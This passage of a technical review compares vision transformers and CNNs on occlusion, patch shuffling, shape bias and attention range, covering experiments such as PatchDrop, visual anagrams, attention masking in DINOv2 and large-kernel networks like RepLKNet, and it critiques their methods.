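Black squares add edges to the photograph, and a CNN's early filters respond to edges. Filling the squares with the average colour, a random colour or random pixels affected ResNet-50 about as much as black. Filling them with a blurred copy of the original content did less harm, but the blurred copy also keeps some information about the object.

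The size of the squares matters as well. If a random half of an $n$ by $n$ grid is black, about half of the $2n(n-1)$ borders between neighbouring squares separate black from visible, and each border is $224/n$ pixels long. The total length of false edge is then

$$L\approx\tfrac12\cdot 2n(n-1)\cdot\frac{224}{n}=224\,(n-1).$$

This gives 2,912 pixels for a 14 by 14 grid and 672 for a 4 by 4 grid, with the same area hidden. False edges should therefore do less harm when the squares are large. Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues found a weaker effect on ResNet-50 with very large squares, and Naseer and colleagues found that a 4 by 4 grid considerably narrowed the gap between ViTs and CNNs. But Naseer and colleagues explain the narrowing differently, arguing that large squares can hide every useful part of an object and leave any network with too little information.

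Naseer and colleagues also tested where the damage arises inside ResNet-50 by setting random features to zero at different depths. Zeroing 25% of the features that enter the first stage reduced accuracy to 0.14%. The same loss at the entrance to the second, third and fourth stages left accuracy at 45%, 69% and 74%. Just before the final averaging, even a 75% loss left it at 73.6%. So the final average works well with most of its inputs missing, and the harm comes from what the convolutional layers compute from the gaps. Random zeros inside a network differ from black squares in an image, but Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached a compatible result with real masks. They applied the mask to the CNN's intermediate grids as well as to the image, so that the network processed only the visible parts. This greatly reduced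 the bias in networks that have no attention.

Balasubramanian and Feizi also warn that the outline of a mask can reveal the class. The black squares in salient PatchDrop roughly trace the object, so a network could get some of its correct answers from their outline.

Naseer and colleagues attribute the ViTs' tolerance to attention, which can shift to the visible patches because its weights depend on what each patch contains. When they applied one fixed mask to the whole validation set, DeiT-B's early layers attended to all areas and its later layers mostly to visible ones. They also shrank each image to 128 by 128 pixels and placed it in a corner of a black 224 by 224 frame. DeiT-S scored 62.9% on average and ResNet-50 scored 5.4%. The black area meets the picture along only two straight lines, so a mosaic of false edges can't explain all of ResNet-50's drop in accuracy. The results fit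 the idea that attention shifts, but they don't show that the shift causes the tolerance. Testing this would require holding the attention weights fixed and checking whether accuracy collapses.

PatchDrop also favours ViTs because its squares line up with their patches. A visible patch produces an undamaged token, and all black patches produce the same token apart from the position embedding. To remove this advantage, Naseer and colleagues shifted the masks out of line with the patches, tried grids that don't match the patches, such as 8 by 8, and blacked out individual pixels. ViTs did best when the squares were whole multiples of their patches, and ViT-L lost much of its accuracy with shifted masks. Alignment therefore increases the ViTs' advantage but isn't the source of it, because they stayed ahead of ResNet-50 in all of these tests, including the one with single pixels, which damages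 nearly every token.

Differences in training could also explain the ViT's tolerance of occlusion. DeiT's training includes images with erased rectangles and images mixed from two sources, so it already involves occlusion. But Jain and colleagues trained both of their networks with only random cropping and flipping, and the ViT was still far more tolerant. A ViT therefore doesn't need DeiT's augmentations to be tolerant, although the two networks' training schemes differed in other ways. When Jain and colleagues retrained both networks with half of the squares missing, ResNet-50's predictions became much more stable as more squares were removed, while the ViT's tolerance changed little.

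Pretraining can have a similar effect. *Architecture-Agnostic Masked Image Modeling* (2022) used the DeiT recipe to fine-tune a ViT-S and a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes, and found that both networks tolerated missing patches better if they had first learned to fill in hidden parts of images. ViTs can also gain from training on incomplete images. *PatchDropout* (2022) removed random tokens during training and found that this improved accuracy when patches were missing at test time.

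### Newer networks and natural obstructions

ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and its results exaggerate the weakness of CNNs in general. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) tested newer networks by randomly dropping patches from images that nearly all the networks classified correctly when whole. At the heaviest level of dropping in one series, ResNet-50 scored 1%, ConvNeXt-T 58%, ViT-S 77% and Swin-T 88%. A modern CNN thus closes much of the gap with the ViT, but not all of it. Swin attends within local windows and classifies from an average over all its tokens, so a network can evidently tolerate missing patches without a class token or image-wide attention in every layer.

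The remaining gap may depend on the artificial masks. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) compared Swin with ConvNeXt. Swin often classified images correctly with 75% of the patches missing, while ConvNeXt's accuracy collapsed much sooner. But on simulated images with natural-looking occlusion, the two performed almost identically. Swin V2, a later version, tolerated occlusion less well than ConvNeXt, even though it received larger images.

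Other work does find an advantage for transformers with natural obstructions. *Are Deep Learning Models Robust to Partial Object Occlusion* (2024) introduced a benchmark with real and artificial occlusion, on which ViTs were more accurate than CNNs and only modestly worse than people. Objects seen through holes in fences or leaves were the hardest, especially for CNNs. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) found a similar pattern in CLIP models, which are newer image encoders. The CNN and transformer versions had similar accuracy on unobstructed vehicles, but the transformers were substantially better when the obstruction was scattered across the picture, like a grid or rain. Fences, leaves and rain break an object into pieces with many borders, much as PatchDrop does. The false-edge explanation predicts that CNNs would have difficulty with such obstructions,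 although none of these comparisons isolates edges from the other effects of occlusion.

The 2025 study also compared two transformer encoders, PE-Core and CLIPA, that have the same architecture and input size. PE-Core was more tolerant, which the study attributes mainly to stronger augmentation and better data.

### Shuffling patches

Randomly shuffling the pieces of an image preserves the content of each piece but destroys the object's overall arrangement. A ViT's output can depend on the order of its patches only through the position embeddings.

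To see why, let the rows of $X$ be the patch tokens without position embeddings, and let $\Pi$ be a permutation matrix, so that $\Pi X$ has the same rows in a different order. The queries, keys and values then become $\Pi Q$, $\Pi K$ and $\Pi V$. The softmax works row by row, so reordering its input only reorders its output, and $\Pi^{\top}\Pi$ is the identity matrix. Hence

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\Pi QK^{\top}\Pi^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)\Pi V=\Pi\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{D_h}}\right)V .$$

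The per-token networks and the shortcuts treat each token separately, so they also preserve the reordering. If $F$ stands for the whole stack of layers, $F(\Pi X)=\Pi F(X)$. Averaging over the $N$ tokens removes the order altogether:

$$\frac1N\mathbf 1^{\top}\Pi F(X)=\frac1N\mathbf 1^{\top}F(X).$$

The same holds for a class token, which stays fixed and attends to the same set of patches in any order. Such a ViT cannot distinguish a photograph of a cat from the same patches in random order.

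This argument requires the patches to stay whole. A 14 by 14 shuffle moves each 16-pixel patch as a unit, so the network receives the original patch contents with the wrong position embeddings. An 8 by 8 shuffle moves 28-pixel pieces whose borders cut through patches, so some patches have contents that were not in the photograph. A finer shuffle only adds more seams for a CNN, but Naseer and colleagues found that DeiT models' accuracy peaked when the number of shuffled pieces equalled the 196 patches, as this reasoning predicts.

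DeiT models kept more accuracy under shuffling than CNNs, and a DeiT without position embeddings kept more than one with them. Naseer and colleagues conclude that position embeddings add only limited information about the structure of an image. They trained the small DeiT-T with different patch sizes and report that smaller patches made it more sensitive to shuffling and less accurate on intact images. The loss of accuracy is unexpected, since Qin and colleagues measured 77.6% for a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches and 72.5% with 32-pixel patches. The DeiT-T models with smaller patches may have trained poorly, which would make them weak evidence about how patch size affects sensitivity to shuffling.

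Qin and colleagues' results suggest that position matters more than Naseer and colleagues allow. Their ViT-B/16 scored 84.1% on intact 384-by-384-pixel images but 57.8% when they shuffled 32-by-32-pixel pieces, each containing four whole patches. Every patch stayed intact, so the 26-point loss comes entirely from putting patches in the wrong places.

With 24-pixel pieces, which cut through the patches, the ViT's accuracy fell to 32.9%, compared with 9.2% for a similar CNN. Qin and colleagues infer that a ViT's tolerance comes partly from its non-overlapping patches. This is plausible, but the 24-pixel shuffle also makes 256 pieces instead of 144, and smaller pieces would probably have reduced accuracy even without cutting any patches.

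### The conflict between shuffling and shape bias

A network that recognises an elephant from shuffled pieces is not relying on where the trunk is relative to the legs, yet researchers often describe this as a strength. *CODI* (2026), which presents a method for training ViTs without labels, counts a slight gain on shuffled images and larger gains on images with hidden patches as improved robustness. In Burgert and colleagues' suppression test, the gain on shuffled images would count as weaker dependence on shape.

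When a ViT's training is changed, its shape bias and tolerance of shuffling move in opposite directions. After training on Stylized ImageNet, which raises shape bias sharply, the DeiT models of Naseer and colleagues tolerated shuffling no better than a ResNet-50 trained on the same images, and in some cases less well. They still tolerated hidden patches better than the ResNet-50 did. When Qin and colleagues trained ViTs only on images with shuffled, rotated or replaced patches, the models became less biased toward shape, and their share of texture answers on cue-conflict images rose by 4.9 to 31.1 points.

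Comparisons between architectures look different, because DeiT has both a higher shape bias than ResNet-50 and a higher tolerance of shuffling. Part of the explanation may be that a correct answer on a shuffled image shows that a network can do without the global arrangement, but a wrong answer doesn't show that it needed the arrangement. Shuffling creates false edges where the pieces meet, and ResNet-50 may fail because of them, so its low score is compatible with a heavy dependence on texture.

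Local shape also survives shuffling. A 32-pixel piece can contain an eye, an ear or a length of outline, and a network that uses such parts can classify a cue-conflict image by shape without using their arrangement. A ViT could therefore have both a moderately high shape bias and a high tolerance of shuffling.

CNNs can also gain this tolerance through training. *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* (2023) reports that modern CNNs trained on images containing patches from other images tolerated shuffling as well as ViTs did. The same training improved accuracy on occluded images for CNNs but not for ViTs.

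### Training against the features that survive

Qin and colleagues tested whether the features that survive shuffling are useful for ordinary classification. A ViT-B/16 trained only on shuffled images scored 79.1% on intact ones, about five points below the normally trained model. High accuracy on ImageNet therefore requires little knowledge of how an object's parts fit together. That knowledge mattered more on unfamiliar images. Accuracy fell by 17 points on ImageNet-R, a collection of cartoons and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes.

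They then tried to make ViTs rely less on these features through what they call negative augmentation. Ordinary augmentation alters an image and keeps its label. Negative augmentation alters the image so heavily that the label should no longer apply, and penalises the network for a confident answer. They used three alterations:

- Shuffling the patches.
- Turning each patch by a random multiple of 90 degrees.
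- Covering the centre of the image with patches from its border.

If $x$ is the original image, $y$ its label and $\tilde x$ the altered version, the training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}(x,y)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{neg}}(\tilde x),\qquad \mathcal L_{\text{neg}}(\tilde x)=-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log p_k(\tilde x).$$

Here $\mathcal L_{\text{ce}}$ is the usual classification loss, $p_k$ is the probability that the network gives to class $k$, $K$ is the number of classes and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. Another version of the loss pushes the predictions for $x$ and $\tilde x$ apart.

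Using rotated patches as negatives when training a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-1k raised its accuracy on intact images from 77.6% to 78.2%, and on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions, from 50.8% to 52.4%. The share of texture answers on cue-conflict images fell from 71.7% to 66.5%. For a stronger model pretrained on ImageNet-21k, using shuffled patches as negatives lowered that share from 57.5% to 56.4% or 54.7%, depending on the version of the loss.

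The training reduced accuracy on the altered images almost to chance but moved the balance between shape and texture by only one to five points, possibly because a network can satisfy the penalty by detecting seams and giving a uniform answer, without changing how it processes an intact photograph. If so, losing the tolerance of shuffling would be weak evidence of what the network uses in ordinary images.

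Qin and colleagues say that the trained ViTs behave more like people, who mostly cannot recognise the altered images. However, they did not test people. In an easier test by Burgert and colleagues, with only 16 categories, human participants kept 76% of their accuracy on shuffled images, so a network that scores near chance on every shuffled image may have become less like people.

### Which causes the tests can separate

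The clearest evidence is for the effect of training. Retraining on images with missing squares makes ResNet-50 much more tolerant of occlusion, and patch mixing makes modern CNNs do as well as ViTs on shuffled images. But ViT-S tolerated occlusion far better than ResNet-50 when both had the same basic augmentations, so something in the architecture, or in the parts of the training recipe that still differed, gives ViTs a tolerance that CNNs need specific training to gain.

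Image-wide attention probably doesn't explain the tolerance of missing patches, because Swin's attention is local and Swin tolerated missing patches better than ViT-S did. Swin also mostly lacks the plain ViTs' lead in shape bias, which suggests that tolerance of occlusion and shape bias have different causes. But the networks also differ in training and design, so only a test of a ViT with restricted attention and an otherwise identical recipe could isolate the effect of attention range.

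Patching clearly contributes to this tolerance, since accuracy depends on whether masks and shuffled pieces line up with the patches. How much it contributes is unknown, because none of these experiments used a ViT with overlapping patches while keeping everything else the same.

The tests cannot distinguish smoothing from attention that shifts to visible patches. The average of a random half of the tokens is usually close to the average of all of them, so plain averaging could make a ViT tolerant of missing patches even if its attention weights did not depend on what the patches contain. Attention that shifts to visible patches would produce the same tolerance. Under the smoothing hypothesis, fine texture fades as tokens pass through the layers, but neither PatchDrop nor shuffling measures whether this happens.

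## Whether the range of attention produces shape use

According to the range hypothesis, a ViT learns global shape more easily than a CNN because a single attention layer can relate distant parts of an object, such as a cat's ear and its tail. A CNN needs many layers to relate them, so it relies on texture and small parts, which it can detect in fewer layers.

To confirm the hypothesis, studies would have to show that trained ViTs not only have long connections but use them to relate the parts of an object. They would also have to show that networks with a shorter range rely less on shape when trained the same way.

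### How far trained networks attend

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured range by attention distance. For one head, let $A_{ij}$ be the weight that patch $i$ gives to patch $j$, and let $r_i$ be the position of the centre of patch $i$ in pixels. With $N$ patches, the head's mean attention distance on one image is

$$\bar d=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}A_{ij}\,\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert ,$$

and averaging over many images gives the head's final value.

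Suppose a row has four patches, each 16 pixels wide. If the leftmost patch gives itself a weight of 0.7 and each of the others 0.1, its average attention distance is 0.1 × 16 + 0.1 × 32 + 0.1 × 48 = 9.6 pixels. If it gives all four a weight of 0.25, the distance is 24 pixels. The head's attention distance is the mean of these distances over all the patches.

A head that weighted all 196 patches of a 224-pixel image equally would have a mean attention distance of almost 117 pixels, more than half the width of the image. But in the first layer, such a head would only average the whole image, and rearranging the patches would not change the average. A long attention distance therefore shows that a head combines information from distant patches, but not that the network uses that information to relate parts.

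In *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021) measured attention distance over 5,000 images, mainly in ViTs trained on JFT-300M. In the two lowest layers, some heads attended locally and others across the whole image, as Dosovitskiy and colleagues had also found. All heads in the two highest layers attended widely.

Whether the lower layers learned to attend locally depended on the training data. Raghu and colleagues found that they did not in ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14 models trained only on ImageNet-1k. These models were also much less accurate. In Dosovitskiy and colleagues' results, ViT-L/16 reached 76.5% on ImageNet after training on ImageNet alone and 87.1% after pretraining on JFT-300M. Raghu and colleagues infer that early layers need local information, which a CNN collects by design and a large ViT learns to collect only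 from a large dataset. Results from hybrid networks, which place a ResNet in front of the transformer, are consistent with this. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that attention in the lower transformer layers of these networks was less strictly local, presumably because the convolutions had already collected the local information.

These results raise some doubt about a simple version of the hypothesis, in which long-range attention in the early layers makes ViTs use shape. If that were true, large ViTs trained only on ImageNet should use shape more than the same models trained on JFT-300M. Raghu and colleagues studied attention and features rather than shape use, so their results don't test this prediction.

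They did test whether long range leads to different features. Their measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares two layers by asking whether they treat the same pairs of images as similar. If $K$ and $L$ are the tables of similarities between images in the two layers, and $K'$ and $L'$ are the same tables after centring, then

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\langle K',L'\rangle}{\lVert K'\rVert\,\lVert L'\rVert},$$

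where the numerator sums the products of matching entries. Raghu and colleagues grouped the heads in a ViT's first block by attention distance and compared each group with the lower layers of a ResNet. The most local heads were the most similar to the ResNet, and similarity fell steadily as distance grew. Long-range heads therefore compute something that a ResNet's early layers do not. That need not be shape, since the overall colour of a scene and the type of background also take a wide view to detect.

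The networks' ranges also differed in later layers. Using gradients from 32 images, Raghu and colleagues found that a ResNet's effective receptive field grows gradually, while a ViT's becomes much more global about halfway through the network. But each ViT token still depends strongly on its own patch, because the shortcut connections carry the patch's content forward.

### What attention can compute and what training makes it compute

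*A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, 2025) gives an example of a single attention layer, with weights set by hand, that detects a shape. Each token represents one pixel and contains a number $b_i$, which is 1 for black and 0 for white, and a vector that identifies the pixel's position. The shape is a list $\Delta$ of offsets from a reference pixel. For example, a small cross consists of the reference pixel and its four neighbours.

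The layer uses linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Its query and key weights ignore colour and give a score of 1 to every pixel at one of the listed offsets and 0 to every other pixel. Its value weights ignore position and pass on only $b_j$. The output at pixel $i$ is then

$$y_i=\sum_{j}\mathbf 1\,[\,j-i\in\Delta\,]\;b_j ,$$

where $j-i$ stands for the offset between the two pixels. This is the number of black pixels at the listed offsets. For the cross, an output of 5 means that all five pixels are black. The offsets can be as far apart as the image allows, whereas one layer of 3 by 3 filters cannot detect a pattern wider than three pixels.

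The construction is flawed as a shape detector because a completely black image also gives 5. The count does not depend on whether the surroundings are white. The construction also needs a separate dimension for every position, so a 224 by 224 image requires 50,176 dimensions and a table of about 2.5 billion scores. A ViT keeps these numbers smaller by using patches instead of pixels.

The sum is a convolution with a filter large enough to cover $\Delta$, whose weights are 1 at each listed offset and 0 elsewhere. The example therefore shows that long range has an advantage over short range, but not that attention has one over convolution. If range is the cause, a CNN with very large filters should gain the same benefit.

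Ustaomeroglu and Qu also prove that training can find the right weights when the correct outputs are sums of pairwise effects and the examples are varied enough. There is no such guarantee for training on ImageNet labels. Training pushes a network towards using any feature that predicts the class, and texture or a single part of the object is often enough.

In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022) give a theoretical result that bears more directly on what transformers learn in training. They invented a dataset in which the patches of an image belong to fixed groups, and the patches in a group need not be neighbours. In one group, every patch contains a feature whose sign matches the label. Elsewhere the feature appears occasionally, with a random sign. They proved that a one-layer transformer could classify these images correctly while ignoring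 the groups. They also proved that a simplified ViT, whose attention depends only on position, nevertheless learns which patches belong together when trained by gradient descent.

This outcome changed when another experiment used independent random noise as patches and a small convolutional network to supply the labels. A one-layer ViT reached a low test error, but its position embeddings did not reflect the groups that determined the labels. So attention does not always learn a spatial structure that it could represent, even when the network classifies well.

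A model can also learn groups of patches without learning shape. In Jelassi and colleagues' dataset, the label depends on the sum over a group, so swapping two patches within the group doesn't change the label. A ViT that had learned only this kind of structure would represent which positions go together, but not that an elephant's trunk belongs in front of its legs.

A ViT can do most of the ImageNet task with long-range attention and no knowledge of how the patches are arranged, so training on ImageNet does little to make it learn their layout. Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 without position embeddings, which leaves attention its full range but removes all information about the order of the patches. On an ImageNet test in which a linear classifier learned from five images per class, accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 64.2% for the ordinary version.

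### Pictures made of the same pieces

A researcher can test whether a network uses the arrangement of parts by keeping the parts the same and changing only their arrangement. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) did this with pairs of pictures. In one pair, sixteen square pieces form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in another.

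They made the pictures with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at each step. At each step, the model estimated the noise twice, once for the picture in its first arrangement, with a prompt for the first animal, and once for the rearranged picture, with a prompt for the second. The program moved the second estimate back into the first arrangement, added the two estimates and updated the picture. After many steps, the picture matched the first animal in the first arrangement and the second animal when rearranged. The finished images are 256 pixels wide, so each piece in the 4 by 4 grid is 64 pixels wide. The images look like paintings in black on grey, and together they show nine kinds of animal: bear, bunny, cat, elephant, frog, lizard, tiger, turtle and wolf.

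The Configural Shape Score counts a pair only if the network recognises both animals. For $N$ pairs, with $x_i^{(1)}$ and $x_i^{(2)}$ as the two pictures and $y_i^{(1)}$ and $y_i^{(2)}$ as their correct labels,

$$\text{score}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left[f(x_i^{(1)})=y_i^{(1)}\ \text{and}\ f(x_i^{(2)})=y_i^{(2)}\right],$$

where $f$ is the network's choice among the nine animals. Random guessing gives 1/81, or about 1.2%. A network that responded only to the contents of the pieces would give the same answer to both pictures and would never get both right. Unlike shape bias, the score can't rise merely because a network has become worse at using texture.

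The pieces differed slightly between the images that the networks received, because Doshi and colleagues cropped each picture to its central 224 pixels, which trimmed 16 pixels from every outer edge. A piece in a corner therefore lost some content, which reappeared if the piece moved to the middle.

They tested 86 trained networks and a group of people, who saw each picture for 750 milliseconds, then half a second of noise, and then chose among nine icons. The best networks came close to the human score. The human test used 144 images in 72 pairs, and the published percentages for the networks also match whole numbers of pairs out of 72.

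| Network | Training | Configural Shape Score | Pairs out of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | Class labels | 2.78% | 2 |
| BagNet-17 | Class labels | 1.38% | 1 |
| BagNet-33 | Class labels | 5.5% | 4 |
| ResNet-50 | Class labels | 16.67% | 12 |
| ViT-B/16 | Class labels | 23.61% | 17 |
| DINOv2-B/14 | Images without labels | 61.11% | 44 |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.78% | 56 |
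| EVA-CLIP G/14 | Images with captions | 77.78% | 56 |

The most important comparison for the range hypothesis is between ResNet-50 and the ViT-B/16 trained on class labels. The ResNet solved twelve pairs, and the ViT solved five more. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the ViT solved all twelve of the ResNet's pairs and five others. Even then, if the networks were equally good, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that all five differing pairs favoured the same network, which misses the usual 1-in-20 standard. These scores therefore provide almost no evidence that attention across the whole image makes a network better at recognising arrangements.

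The two ViT-B/16 models differ by far more, 39 pairs. Both cut the image into the same patches, allow attention between all of them and have similar ImageNet accuracy (76.35% for the model trained on labels and 74.96% for SigLIP). Long-range attention is evidently not enough to produce a high score. What the two models learned from made a much bigger difference than the five pairs between the labelled ViT and the CNN.

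Long-range attention could still be necessary for a high score. The highest scores all belong to transformers, but all the caption-trained networks that Doshi and colleagues list are also transformers. Without a CNN trained in the same way, we can't tell from the study whether training on captions is enough by itself or works only in combination with attention.

Some of the gap may also come from the style of the pictures. ImageNet photographs include few black-and-grey paintings, while DINOv2, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP were trained on larger and more varied collections. ResNet-50 may therefore fail to recognise a painted wolf because of the painting style rather than the arrangement. Testing each network on paintings in the same style that are not anagrams would separate these explanations. Until then, a high score is good evidence that a network uses arrangement, but a low score is weak evidence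 that it doesn't.

### Shape bias without recognition of arrangement

Doshi and colleagues also examined three ways of raising shape bias: training on stylized images, training on adversarial images, and letting only the most active units in each layer pass on their output. All three raised shape bias substantially, and the last two raised it more when applied more strongly. None of them raised the Configural Shape Score much.

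Across all 86 networks, the two measures had a correlation of 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. Local parts can be enough to produce a shape answer, so the plain ViTs' lead in shape bias could be real without coming from the use of global shape.

In the standard cue-conflict images, the conflicting texture covers the background as well as the object. When Doshi and colleagues used images with the texture only on the object, shape bias rose consistently across their networks. In ordinary networks, it rose as much as stylized training raises it on the standard images. Since this change affects neither the object's shape nor the network, a large part of a low shape bias can come from the amount of texture in the picture.

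The Configural Shape Score also predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with tolerance of noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias. For reliance on the foreground rather than the background, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.32. These correlations do not show that recognising arrangements causes the other abilities, because many of the 86 networks are variants of one another, and large, varied training sets could improve all of these scores together.

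### Whether local cues could solve the puzzles

When the pieces move, new contours form where their edges meet. A network might recognise the wolf from a few of these junctions and ignore the overall arrangement. Doshi and colleagues call this border hacking and use BagNets to test for it.

BagNets replace most of ResNet-50's 3 by 3 filters with 1 by 1 filters, which do not widen the receptive field. This limits the receptive fields of the three versions to 9, 17 and 33 pixels. Each version computes evidence for each class from every small window and averages it, regardless of where the windows are. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the three versions score 41.4%, 55.1% and 61.3%, respectively.

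On the anagrams they solved two, one and four pairs, little more than the one pair expected from guessing. BagNet-33's failure is the most informative because many of its windows included a junction between pieces. In a 224-pixel image with three seams in each direction, about three quarters of all possible 33-pixel windows cross a seam, compared with about a fifth of 9-pixel windows.

But a window of 33 pixels covers barely half the width of a piece. A unit with a receptive field of 100 pixels could detect an ear formed by two neighbouring pieces without using the position of the legs. The BagNet results make very short-range solutions unlikely, but they don't rule out solutions at this intermediate range. The BagNets also score only 8 to 11 pairs below ResNet-50, whose theoretical receptive field is wider than the image.

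### How the pieces and the animal affect a network's features

Doshi and colleagues then looked inside the networks by measuring the similarity of their features for three kinds of image pair, with 60 pairs of each:

- The same pieces forming different animals.
- Different pieces forming different animals.
- Different pieces forming the same animal.

In the early layers of EVA-CLIP G/14, pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar features. Just past the middle of the network, the features of pictures showing the same animal began to grow more similar, and in the later layers they became the most similar. By the last layer, sharing pieces no longer made any difference. In ResNet-50, pictures made of the same pieces had the most similar features at every layer, and showing the same animal had only a slight effect at the end of the network.

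To compare all the networks, Doshi and colleagues reduced these patterns to two numbers. The first, the influence of the pieces, is how much more similar pictures of two different animals are when they share their pieces. The second, the influence of category, is how much more similar pictures are when they show the same animal. In the last layer, the Configural Shape Score correlated at −0.70 with the first and 0.80 with the second.

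These correlations follow partly from how the score works. A classifier uses the last layer, so a network that classifies both animals correctly must represent them differently there, even if they share pieces. The layer-by-layer results also show that the change happens in the middle of EVA-CLIP rather than all at once before the classifier, but they don't show what causes it. One possible cause is attention between distant patches, which Doshi and colleagues tested directly.

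### Blocking attention between distant patches

The test used DINOv2-B/14, which divides a 224-pixel image into a 16 by 16 grid of 256 patches. At a chosen attention block, Doshi and colleagues restricted which patches each patch could attend to. Under "attend inside", a patch could attend only to patches within one or two steps, counted along rows and columns. Under "attend outside", it could attend only to patches beyond that distance. The class token kept its full attention in both conditions.

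"Attend inside" greatly reduced the Configural Shape Score and changed the class token, with the largest effects in the middle blocks, while "attend outside" had little or no effect. Doshi and colleagues conclude that interactions beyond two patches are necessary and sufficient for the class token and the score.

The two masks are very unequal, though. The number of patches within $r$ steps, including the patch itself, is at most

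$$1+4(1+2+\dots+r)=2r^2+2r+1,$$

which is 5 for one step and 13 for two. With a radius of 2, "attend outside" removes no more than 13 of a patch's 256 connections, or about 5%. "Attend inside" removes at least 243, or about 95%. With a radius of 1, the numbers are 5 and 251. A network may well survive the loss of 5% of its connections and fail after the loss of 95%, whatever their length.

Several other features of the test make "attend inside" the harsher condition. The softmax forces the remaining weights to sum to one, so a few neighbours receive all the weight that the whole image used to share. Under "attend outside", a patch cannot attend to itself, but the shortcut still carries its content forward. The network was also not retrained after masking, so later blocks received inputs unlike any in training. A fall in the score might therefore reflect a general breakdown rather than the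 loss of arrangement in particular.

A fairer control, which the study does not include, would let each patch attend to 13 patches chosen at random from the whole image. This would remove as many connections as "attend inside" but keep some of the long ones. If the score stayed high, the length of the connections would matter, but if it fell just as far, their number would explain the result. Because connections carry different amounts of weight, the study also needed a control that removed equal shares of attention instead of equal numbers of patches.

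Doshi and colleagues report a result that partly answers the objection. They applied the same masks to the ViT-B/16 trained on labels, which has a 14 by 14 grid. "Attend inside" with a radius of 2 removes at least 183 of each patch's 196 connections, about 93%, yet it disrupted this network less than it disrupted DINOv2. If only the number of missing connections mattered, the two networks should have been disrupted about equally.

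Comparing scores gives weaker evidence than comparing class tokens, because a network that starts with 17 correct pairs can lose fewer than one that starts with 44. The change in the class token doesn't have this limit, and it was also smaller in the ViT-B/16. So DINOv2 probably depends more on exchange between patches across the image. But the labelled ViT can attend over the same range and uses it less, which again suggests that the difference comes from training rather than range.

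The masks also show why attention distance is a poor guide to how much long-range attention a network needs. The highest layers attended the most widely in Raghu and colleagues' ViTs, but restricting attention in DINOv2's last blocks to close neighbours did little harm. The two studies used differently trained networks, but a simple possible explanation is that the patch tokens already contain the distant information they need by the last blocks, and the class token can still collect it from all of them.

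### Large filters and small windows

If range produces shape use, a network should not need attention to use shape. In *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2022) built a suitable test case, RepLKNet. This CNN follows the general layout of Swin but replaces attention with very large filters, with widths of 31, 29, 27 and 13 in its four stages.

Filters this large would normally need a lot of computation and many parameters. RepLKNet reduces both with depth-wise convolution, in which each filter processes only one channel, while separate 1 by 1 filters mix the channels. With the large filters, the network uses 18.6% more computation and 10.4% more parameters than a version with 3 by 3 filters in all four stages.

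For a 224-pixel image, Swin's layout gives grids that are 56, 28, 14 and 7 positions wide. In the first stage, a filter of width 31 spans about 124 pixels. In the third, a filter of width 27 reaches 13 positions each way, which is enough to connect any two positions on the 14 by 14 grid. In the fourth, a filter of width 13 does the same on the 7 by 7 grid. In these later stages, RepLKNet can relate any two parts of an image in one layer, as a ViT can, although its filter weights are the same for every image.

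Ding and colleagues report that enlarging the filters of a CNN raises its shape bias. This is the most direct support for the range hypothesis, because it increases range without adding attention. It also fits Kim and colleagues' finding that, among CNNs with simple training, shape sensitivity rises with the width of the receptive field.

The gain could come from the reach of a single layer or from the reach of the whole network. Stacking more small filters does not seem to be a substitute for using large ones, since Ding and colleagues found that going from ResNet-101 to ResNet-152 hardly widened the effective receptive field. They also widened the filters from 3 by 3 to 13 by 13 in only the last stage of MobileNet V2, a small CNN whose receptive field is already very large at that depth. ImageNet accuracy rose from 71.8% to 72.0%. On Cityscapes, where a network labels every pixel of a street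 scene, the overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 72.3% to 74.6%. Connecting distant parts of an image directly in one layer can therefore help even when a stack of layers already connects them indirectly, although labelling regions does not test shape bias.

Ding and colleagues observed that networks with large filters have trouble capturing local detail if they lack shortcuts. Using 13 by 13 filters throughout MobileNet V2 raised accuracy slightly when the network had shortcuts, but lowered it from 68.7% to 54.0% when it didn't. Raghu and colleagues found that well-trained ViTs keep some local heads. Both findings suggest that a network benefits from long range only if it also keeps short-range information.

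Later work on large filters shows that range is not the only influence on shape bias. *UniRepLKNet* (2023) describes another large-filter CNN, which gave 20% more answers by shape than RepLKNet when both had trained on the larger ImageNet-22k dataset. Since both networks have large filters, the change from small filters to large ones can't explain this gain. All of these results concern shape bias, which can rise without the network getting better at recognising arrangements. Doshi and colleagues don't list either network among the families they tested, so it is unclear whether large filters would raise the Configural Shape Score.

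Swin provides the opposite test, because it has attention but limits its range. Its windows are seven tokens wide and its initial patch size is 4 pixels, so a window covers 28 pixels in the first stage, 56 in the second, 112 in the third and the whole image only in the last. Swin shifts the windows between layers so that information can cross their borders, but it still combines information from distant parts of the image gradually, as a CNN does.

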